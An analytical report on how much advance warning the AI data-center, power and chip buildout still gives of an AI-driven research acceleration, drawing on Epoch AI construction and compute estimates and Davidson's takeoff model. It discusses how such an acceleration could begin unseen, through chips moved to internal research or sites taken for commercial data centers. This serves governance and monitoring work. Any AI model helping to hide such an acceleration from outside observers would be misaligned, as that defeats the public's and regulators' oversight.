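# The Data-Center Buildout and Hardware-Based Warning of an AI Takeoff

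## What warning the building of AI hardware was expected to give

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips, and companies keep those chips by the thousand in large industrial buildings called data centers. Since 2024 they have been putting up data centers very fast, for ordinary commercial reasons: they expect to sell what AI can do. As a share of US GDP, leading AI companies are now deploying more capital than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

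AI systems may eventually do enough AI research to make progress much faster, and people who worry about this have long asked whether anyone outside the laboratories would see it coming. One reassuring answer was that such a speed-up would need far more hardware than the world had, and that nobody could build so much of it quickly or in secret. *Hardware-based warning time* is a general name for the advance notice that outsiders would get from seeing this hardware built. If the hardware is already running when the speed-up starts, this answer is much less reassuring. Governments and companies that have to plan for such a speed-up therefore need an estimate of how much of the warning is left.

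### Compute and its uses

In AI, "compute" means both computing power and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Compute is the physical input, since a chip sits in one place, draws electricity and cannot do two users' work at the same moment, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.

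*Training* produces a model by feeding a neural network a great deal of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it does its task well. According to Sastry and colleagues in early 2024, training takes more compute than any other part of development, and the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. *Inference* is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular model runs in a great many copies, and by 2024 inference already used most AI compute. *Research experiments* test whether a new method works and whether a result from a small model holds for a bigger one.

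*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI, divides a laboratory's compute into inference, capability research and safety research. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that wants to do more research can move chips to it from serving customers. The company loses revenue but does not have to build anything.

### How AI could speed up its own development

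An *acceleration* here means a large speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It could start what the literature calls a takeoff or an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months.

The mechanism is a feedback loop. AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as a larger and faster staff, and this leads to better AI systems that take over more tasks. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research at expert level, at running costs like those of today's systems, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early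 in 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

How much warning hardware can give depends largely on what the AI systems improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three cases by their time lags. If AI writes better software, the main delay is training the next model, which takes about three months. If AI designs better chips, factories have to adopt the design and produce a stock of the new chips, which takes many months. If AI and robots build more chip factories, each round takes years. A *software-driven acceleration* comes from better algorithms, data and methods on a fixed stock of chips, so its speed does not depend on the pace of construction. It may still run short of compute for experiments,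 though the evidence on that is mixed.

### The argument that hardware would give warning

Nobody seems to have written the older reasoning down as a formal argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. More capable AI needs more compute, and an acceleration would need a great deal more than exists.
2. More compute means more buildings, more electrical power and more chips.
3. These take years to build and cost billions of dollars, and outsiders can see them going up.
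4. So outsiders get time to react before the acceleration arrives.

A related early argument appears in Sandberg (2010), *Why early singularities are softer*, a note on a talk with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine that researchers can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and any intelligence explosion can go only as fast as people add hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers are stuck, so when somebody finds the missing idea there is enough hardware to run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that an early acceleration would be slower and more predictable, and a late one would be sharp. In this account, hardware slows the acceleration only if it is scarce when the AI becomes good enough.

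Shulman also supplied many of the core ideas for *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), the report that put compute at the center of the discussion. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The unit of measurement is *effective compute*, physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a company train the same model with half the computation, its effective compute has doubled, even though it has bought no new hardware.

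Davidson's best guess was that AI for all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI for 20% of them, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times seeming plausible. The next step is to ask how fast the largest training run can grow, and three factors multiply together to give its size:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

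Davidson guessed that world spending on compute would double about every three years, based on the chip industry's past revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. In a simple calculation with only human effort, the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to close. In a fuller model, where AI does a growing part of the research, it takes about five. Across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, the 10th percentile 0.8 and the 90th 12.5, counting only runs that reached full automation before 2100. Davidson's own estimate, adjusted for what the model leaves out, had a median of three years and a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

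Three years is short for a change of that size, but it is long enough for the public to notice permit applications, building sites and chip orders. This is probably why the compute-centered view came to seem comforting. But construction accounts for surprisingly little of the growth it projects. If spending on compute doubles every three years, it grows about sixfold in eight years, while the gap to be closed is a factor of ten thousand. Better chips add to that, and somebody has to make and install them. But two other contributions require no new buildings. In the simple calculation, moving a larger share of the world's chips onto the largest training run adds a factor of ten, and software improving at the rate Davidson assumed adds another factor of about twelve.

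In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a January 2023 post on the draft report, Davidson says openly that the reallocation of chips plays a central role in every takeoff that lasts under a year. In the report, he also expects superintelligence within a year of AI being able to do all cognitive tasks, mainly through software. The report, where the compute-centered view originated, therefore gives the warning argument weaker support than its reputation suggests.

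There is better evidence that outsiders can see the hardware. Sastry and colleagues wrote that an AI supercomputer in early 2024 had tens of thousands of chips, used up to dozens of megawatts of power (as much as tens of thousands of American households), and filled a building the size of several football fields. It cost up to several billion dollars and needed permits and an allocation of electricity. By one estimate they cited, only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed worldwide in 2023. They proposed that governments use such public information to forecast who could build the most capable AI. But they cautioned that an owner may hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite picture of a data center does not show which models run in it.

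### Notice and delay

"Warning" can mean either notice or delay in this argument, and one can easily occur without the other. *Notice* is the time between the moment when outsiders could see that hardware for an acceleration is being built and the acceleration itself. *Delay* is the time by which missing hardware holds back an acceleration that the AI's abilities would otherwise allow.

A hypothetical company breaks ground in January 2026 on a campus openly intended for automated AI research. The campus opens in January 2028. AI systems that can do the research arrive only in January 2029, and the acceleration begins that month. Outsiders have had three years' notice. There is no delay between the systems' arrival and the acceleration, because the chips were already in place.

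Suppose a second company has AI that is good enough in January 2028, but too few chips to use it. It fits out another site, which the neighbors, the press and the regulators all take for one more data center serving customers. The acceleration begins in July 2029, after a delay of eighteen months that gave outsiders no notice.

In both stories, the acceleration starts once the AI is good enough and enough hardware is running. Delay is how long the AI has to wait for the hardware, and it is zero if the hardware is ready first. Notice is the time between the day an outsider could first have told what the construction was for and the start of the acceleration.

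Advance notice helps only if someone interprets it correctly and acts on it, whereas a delay helps even people who don't know about it. Safety researchers get their extra eighteen months either way, and other signs of what is going on have longer to leak out. The second company's story is also plausible. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research-automating systems internally first, and that much of the automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. Outsiders might then know neither when the AI became good enough nor what the new site was for.

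### Building ahead of need

The four-step argument rests on the assumption that someone first wants an acceleration, then finds that the hardware is missing, and then starts to build. *Front-loading* means building capacity before an acceleration would use it, whatever the builder's reason. A data center that a company builds to serve chatbot customers in 2026 is front-loaded hardware if the company switches it to automated research in 2028, even if no one planned the switch.

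Front-loading removes delay because the years of construction have passed by the time the AI is good enough. Its effect on notice is less clear. The buildings are just as visible, and outsiders may have seen them for longer, but outsiders have also seen a commercial reason for each one.

Writers have used a related term, *hardware overhang*, for several different things. The sense relevant to warning is a state in which much more compute exists than current AI systems use effectively, so that better software can cause a jump. LessWrong's reference page *Computing Overhang* describes a similar situation, in which new algorithms suddenly get far more out of existing computing power. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, emphasizes that by the time anyone has the software for a powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it. Sandberg's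 software-limited case is an overhang in that sense too.

Other uses of "overhang" have less to do with warning from hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word for how far leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially through bigger training runs. That sense comes from the debate about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on AI progress, during which chips keep improving, so that a burst of much larger training runs follows when the ban ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a similar mechanism in its takeoff model, in which a laboratory that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. Some people have also used "overhang" for the fact that running a model takes far less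 compute than training it. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, which is why a newly trained model can appear in a great many copies at once. AI Impacts replied that this usage had become less common.

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, says the term has no agreed definition. When the writer asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. The objection is fair, and it applies to any discussion of overhang that ignores software.

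Front-loading and overhang often occur together, but they are different. If a company builds a million chips two years early and the acceleration requires all of them with the software available at the time, the chips were front-loaded but there is no overhang. If a new algorithm then gets ten times as much work out of the same chips, there is also an overhang.

### Three cases

The amount of warning left depends on how the compute an acceleration would need compares with the compute that companies have or will soon have. The *installed stock* is the chips that are powered and working. The *committed pipeline* is capacity under construction or under contract that does not run yet. For an acceleration inside one company, the relevant compute is what that company owns or can rent, and the world total may be many times larger.

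Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100 units of compute and has another 150 due over the next two years.

**The need exceeds stock and pipeline together.** An acceleration takes 600 units, so the company has to find sites, power and chips for 350 units that nobody has yet ordered. Outsiders can watch it do so for most of the *lead time*, the time from the decision to build or buy hardware to its first use, which is years for large projects. If the company decides to build only when its AI is good enough, the delay is as long as the lead time. The delay is shorter if the company sees the need coming and orders early, but outsiders can still get warning. The four-step argument describes this case.

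**The units still needed are already on order.** An acceleration takes 200 units, and the company will have that many once 100 of the 150 on order are running. Lack of hardware can delay an acceleration only until then, and the remaining delay shrinks with each month of construction. The company has already made every decision it needs to make, so outsiders have no new announcement to watch for. The permits and contracts became visible some time ago, and anyone who did not treat them as a warning then has lost that time.

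An acceleration takes 80 units, which the company's existing stock of chips can cover. The company can move chips from customers to research without delay, and nothing changes at the site that a passer-by or a satellite could see. Outsiders did see the buildings go up, but as commercial data centers. Any further warning has to come from another source, such as figures on how much of a company's research AI is doing.

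A company can move from one case to another without placing new orders. Suppose it starts in the first case, needing 600 units. Suppose also that better software reduces the compute needed for an acceleration in the same way that it reduces training compute in Davidson's framework. Two doublings of software quality then reduce the requirement to 150 units, which is within the pipeline. When the pipeline is finished, the company runs 250 units, so the 150 it needs are within its stock.

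## How long data centers, power plants and chip factories take to build

A company that runs short of compute can rent chips, buy chips, build a new data center with its own power supply, or pay for more chip factories. Each option generally takes longer than the one before, and how far down the list the company has to go depends mainly on the size of the shortfall.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated the lead times. The middle column shows how much one AI company would be investing in compute when it reaches each constraint.

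| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

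Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. Tens of thousands usually have to come from the manufacturer, and Meta waited six months for one batch of 10,000. Upgrading a chip factory requires machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then has to install them and learn to make chips with few defects. Constructing a new factory in the United States takes two and a half to three years, plus time for permits and planning. Epoch AI chose an optimistic figure for power plants: the largest American ones have historically taken two to six years to build.

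### The tenfold rule and the slowdown it predicted

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and lead time grows by four to five years. This is the basis for a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Epoch AI used the rule to forecast a slowdown in compute growth. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. When Epoch AI included longer lead times, the date moved to around 2035.

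Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so on a simple reading the rule adds about two years. The rest presumably comes from how investors behave. The forecast assumes that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. Instead, investors pay for a tenfold expansion and wait until it is running and earning money before deciding on the next. Each wait is longer than the last and adds to the total time.

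Epoch AI had doubts about this. Investors may learn to judge the returns before a data center opens, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up the whole process. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The article's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but elsewhere it allows for four months "instead of 8 months". The rule also covers a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company moved chips to them from other work.

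### What builders have managed since 2024

The most famous exception, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running when the forecast came out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), got it working in 122 days in 2024. The company had been told to expect 24 months, according to a statement quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI retrofitted a closed Electrolux plant to house Colossus 1. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and the first cluster had power in September, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and their energy supply. Colossus 1's 122-day build therefore shows how long it takes to fit out an existing building with rented power. It is a poor guide to building on bare ground, though a company in a hurry can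 look for another empty factory.

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate dates for sites that companies built mostly from the ground up. The durations below come from its records on *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Each duration starts when land clearing becomes visible. IT power is the capacity for the servers alone, and facility power, which includes cooling, is typically 20 to 40% larger.

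| Site | Land clearing | First power after | IT power reached later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 8 months | 946 MW after 15.5 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 16.5 months | 910 MW after 25.5 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | 30 months | 636 MW after 38 months |

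The first three had passed one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power by the dates in the last column. Each had cost $31 billion to $36 billion by then, which puts them at or just above the row for very large data centers in the lead-time table. Two of the three took between two and three years, in line with the table. Colossus 2 was much quicker, and the Atlanta site was slower although it is smaller. Real lead times are longer than these figures because a company has to choose a site, buy it and arrange power before clearing the land. The 2025 estimates for data centers have therefore been fairly accurate.

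Even forecasts made a few months ahead have tended to give dates that were too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, with the low end based on xAI's own projection of 12 months for Colossus 2. It forecast that five sites would reach one gigawatt between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates are for IT power, which can be converted to facility power using the default factors in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 1.2 for companies like Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With those factors, New Carlisle reached one gigawatt in March instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene around November instead of July. The Atlanta site had not reached it, and neither had Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which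 was due in May and had 471 MW of IT power in October.

Smaller projects are delayed as well. Nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 GW once had announced opening dates in 2026, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* now lists only about 200, totaling about 10 GW, as likely to open that year. SynMax sells this kind of data, so it has some interest in making announced dates look unreliable, but the gap is large.

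### Has the slowdown come?

Growth in computing power has not yet slowed, at least at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Newer chips do more work per watt, which accounts for much of the difference between the growth in compute and in power. Colossus 1 had the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e in June 2026.

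One likely reason is that companies did not wait for results from one stage before starting the next. Workers were clearing land at Atlanta, New Carlisle and Abilene, three of the largest sites of 2026, before Colossus 1, the first working cluster of 100,000 H100s, had switched on. Companies may still have waited between later stages, since clearing land for the first few buildings does not commit them to the whole campus. A long lead time by itself only delays growth. If a company starts a site three times as large as the last one every year, and each takes two years to build, it also finishes a site three times as large every year, two years later.

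This is a weak test of the forecast, though. The forecast was about a company's total compute, and a company can set a record at one site by concentrating its chips there. It is also too early to tell, because companies had decided on most of the hardware that came online in 2026 before the forecast was published.

Growth in the computing capacity of the largest data center may be about to slow. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of expected record holders had no site overtaking Colossus 2 until October 2027, and the largest known site at the start of 2028 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. Growing from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in eighteen months means doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. Colossus 2 is itself projected to expand to 1.8 million early in 2027, which would raise the record in the meantime. The list can also include only known projects, and a company that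 broke ground in the summer of 2026 and built as fast as xAI could have a gigawatt site running before the end of 2027.

Planned completion dates can also become earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI used Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 it was projecting completion in 2028.

### Getting power without waiting for the grid

Companies build quickly because delay is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW data center, which is small by current standards. In the model, a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, while a doubling of the electricity price costs $441 million. By these figures, a company would come out ahead paying twice as much for electricity if that let it open a year sooner.

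A major project takes about 22 months from approval to the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are uncertain and exclude the earliest permits and planning. Much of the variation comes from permits and the wait for a grid connection. Connecting a site to the grid takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom.

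Connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid now takes over five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean. A data center that had to wait for a new power plant to be connected would take more than twice as long as the two years they give for a gigawatt site.

So companies put gas turbines next to or near the data center. For Colossus 2, xAI installed them just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the plan at Abilene was to start on power generated from gas at the site and connect to the grid later to scale up.

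Opening a data-center campus in phases saves even more time. In June 2025, Amazon had seven buildings running at New Carlisle, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, while other buildings on the campus still had no roof. Anthropic could use the chips in those seven buildings nine months before the site reached 910 MW.

Factory-built modules could speed up construction. Each data center is now a custom job in which workers assemble networking, cooling and racks on site. Patel and Dean imagine complete computing halls, with racks, cooling and batteries already wired together, that arrive from a factory and slide into place. This would replace about 18 months of on-site work and reduce the need for labor, which they think may become the worst shortage. Abilene alone had over 5,000 workers.

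Meta has tried a cruder shortcut at Prometheus, where it houses many of its servers in weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* shows that this helps little when the power is late. Land clearing for twelve tents at the northern end began in June 2025, and five had roofs by January 2026. At the end of August all twelve looked finished, but none was running because the gas plants meant to supply them were not ready. Six of the tents were due to start running around the end of November, but the other six may have to wait until mid-2028 for their own plant.

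Turbines are scarce because their makers are cautious. The three largest expect to sell about 100 GW of capacity over five years, to all customers. They expanded heavily in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and were nearly ruined when demand collapsed. Makers of transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, have a similar reason for caution, since a new factory pays off only if demand lasts for decades. Patel and Dean still expect money to solve most of these shortages. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, so AI companies could pay double for turbines to get them sooner. That seems right over several years, but paying more does not help a company that needs a turbine within months.

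Building quickly can make a data center less reliable. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene's first buildings opened after only twelve months of round-the-clock work (Epoch AI counts sixteen, from the first land clearing). During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time.

### The slowest link in late 2026

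A data center with power still needs AI chips, which depend on several scarce products. The processor, or logic chip, comes from a leading-edge factory, usually one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A step called advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory.

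Packaging was the tightest of these in 2024 and 2025, but it has eased. TSMC's packaging shortfall should shrink from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The shortage has moved to the factories that make the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the big cloud companies would spend even more if there were enough capacity for memory and advanced logic, especially TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

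Memory looks like the worse of the two. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung also expects it to last for years, and more money does not bring new capacity quickly because manufacturing has become so complex (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. The cleanroom is scheduled to open in the second half of 2028, and volume production is scheduled to start in the third quarter of 2029 (The Korea Times, 2026, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*).

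SK Hynix benefits if its customers believe in a long shortage, since they will then sign longer contracts at higher prices. Investors have been less sure that the shortage will last. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes their worry that record spending will end in oversupply, and in late October SK Hynix's shares were down by half from their mid-year peak. But part of that worry is that AI companies will buy less. In an acceleration they would want to buy much more, so a glut caused by weak demand would not last long.

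On this evidence, memory was the slowest part of the buildout in late 2026, followed closely by advanced logic chips. Power shortages still delayed particular sites, as Meta's tents show. But a company that cannot get power in Ohio can look for it in Texas or Abu Dhabi, whereas every site needs the same few kinds of memory.

### What faster building does to the warning

Suppose a company has built nothing in advance when its AI becomes good enough to drive an acceleration, and it needs another million H100e at a new site. Counting from the first land clearing, it would wait 29 months at the pace of Abilene and less than 16 at the pace of Colossus 2. The faster pace removes more than a year of delay without any front-loading, and outsiders who recognized the site's purpose on the first day would have that much less notice. If a quarter of the chips is enough to begin with, opening the site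 in phases cuts the wait to about eight months, as it did at Colossus 2. The precedent for 100,000 chips in an empty factory is four months.

All these figures assume that the company can get the chips. One company often can, even during a shortage, by outbidding other buyers or by sending the new site chips it has already ordered for customers. If an acceleration needs more chips than the company could obtain from the whole world's output, the company has to wait for new chip and memory factories, which takes far longer. Epoch AI estimates that a leading-edge factory approved in December 2026 will be producing at the end of 2030 or during 2031.

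The time needed to build a chip factory provides the longest hardware-based warning still available, but manufacturers are already shortening it by building early. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company brought the schedule for its giant factory cluster at Yongin forward by twelve years, and warned that even this would not satisfy the demand it expects from AI. Any factory that opens before an acceleration needs its output is front-loaded, just as a data center would be.

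## Counting the computing power already installed and what it is used for

Lead times for new hardware matter only to a company that needs more chips than it can already get, so any estimate of the remaining warning has to start with the number of chips already running. There is no public register of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates the number from chip companies' sales and also adds up the data centers it has found.

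### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. New chips do far more work than old ones, so Epoch AI converts them all to H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, as specified by its maker, by the same figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

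On this measure, the chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in crates or in racks without power. To estimate the installed stock, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that the chips running on a given day are those sold by some earlier date. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, only the chips sold by the end of June were running, about 12 million H100e.

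Three months make such a difference because sales are growing so fast. About 40% of the 20 million had been on the market for less than six months.

There is little evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to install hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A lag that short would support an estimate of 16 million or even more, but Nvidia may record a sale when a chip reaches the company that builds the server, before a data center receives it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. So 16 million is the better guess for the end of 2025, and 12 million is a cautious one.

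The choice between the two matters less than it seems for estimating how much warning is left, because the missing chips exist, have been paid for, and most will be running within months.

Errors in the sales figures may be larger. For most chips, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times its central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this probably changes little because most of the total is less than two years old.

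### The count at the end of 2026

The growth rate lets us estimate the total for late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so each quarter's sales are about 25% larger than the last. Sales in the final quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e (20 million minus 16 million). Growth at the same pace would give the following figures for 2026.

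| Quarter ending | Sold in the quarter (million H100e) | Sold to date (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 | 20 |
| March 2026 | 5 | 25 |
| June 2026 | 6 | 31 |
| September 2026 | 8 | 39 |
| December 2026 | 10 | 49 |

About 39 million H100e are running at the end of 2026 if the lag is one quarter, or about 31 million if it is two. In either case, the installed stock has more than doubled in a year.

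The June figure fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, since 2.6 times 12 million is 31 million. This checks only the arithmetic, because both figures come from the same sales data. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e of these chips in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. The third-quarter shipments are about a quarter of the 8 million in the table, which is plausible given that Google's chips made up about a fifth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

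Epoch AI sees signs in the data that growth has slowed somewhat, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. A slowdown would hardly change the installed stock in December. If sales had not grown at all after June, the total at the end of September would be less than 2 million lower.

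### Counting the buildings

The other method estimates a site's power from the satellite images and permits that Epoch AI also uses to date construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's power, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Analysts count the cooling units around a building and on its roof, measure the fans, and compare them with manufacturers' specifications. At a Google site in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Most cases are less exact, but Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

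How much compute a data center gets from its power depends on which chips it holds. Using Epoch AI's power figures for OpenAI's hardware, 100 MW of IT power runs about 69,000 H100s. The same power runs only about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but each counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), for a total of about 121,000 H100e. Where Epoch AI cannot find out which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

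In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The five largest had grown since the dates in the previous section, apart from Abilene and Atlanta:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
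| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt. The five sites together hold 4.9 million H100 equivalents, perhaps an eighth of the computing power running worldwide, and most of the rest is in buildings that get no news coverage.

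The two methods give different totals mainly because Epoch AI has not found all the buildings. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the AI compute running worldwide on December 3, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss and may together hold a lot of compute. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and covers fewer of those outside the United States. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible cooling fans.

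A world total scaled up from the site count can't independently confirm the sales count, because Epoch AI got the sites' 46% share of that total by comparing them with its own sales figures. At 900 to 1,100 H100e per megawatt, roughly the range between OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and the five sites above, the 99 sites hold 14 to 17 million H100e. Dividing by 46% gives a world total of 31 to 38 million, almost the same as the sales-based estimate.

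The site count is more useful as a minimum. Even if the sales figures were badly wrong, roughly 14 million H100e would still be in buildings with a known address, a measured cooling system and usually a named owner. This is also the part of the stock that an outsider could watch.

### More AI work from each unit of compute

H100e measure how fast a chip can calculate. The measure suits training, which Epoch AI chose it for, but it is a poor guide to how many AI agents the chips can run. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, such as writing and testing a program. Epoch AI found that the amount of agent work the world's chips could do grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. On average, one H100e of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

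The reason is memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. A language model first reads its input and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each stage, the chips do calculations and move data out of memory, and the stage takes about as long as the slower of the two.

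The model reads the input all at once. For 8,000 tokens of input, the calculations take about 1 millisecond per user, and moving the data takes almost no time. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the rack has to fetch all the model's weights from memory again. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so each fetch takes 0.87 milliseconds, which adds up to 0.87 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The rack must also fetch each user's stored conversation record, which adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer.

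Each time the rack fetches the weights, it uses them for every user it is serving at that moment, so serving many users at once is more efficient. Even if the rack reads one group's input while it writes another group's answers, it must serve about 870 users simultaneously before calculation becomes the bottleneck. With fewer users, the processors spend part of their time waiting for memory, and faster processors would not help.

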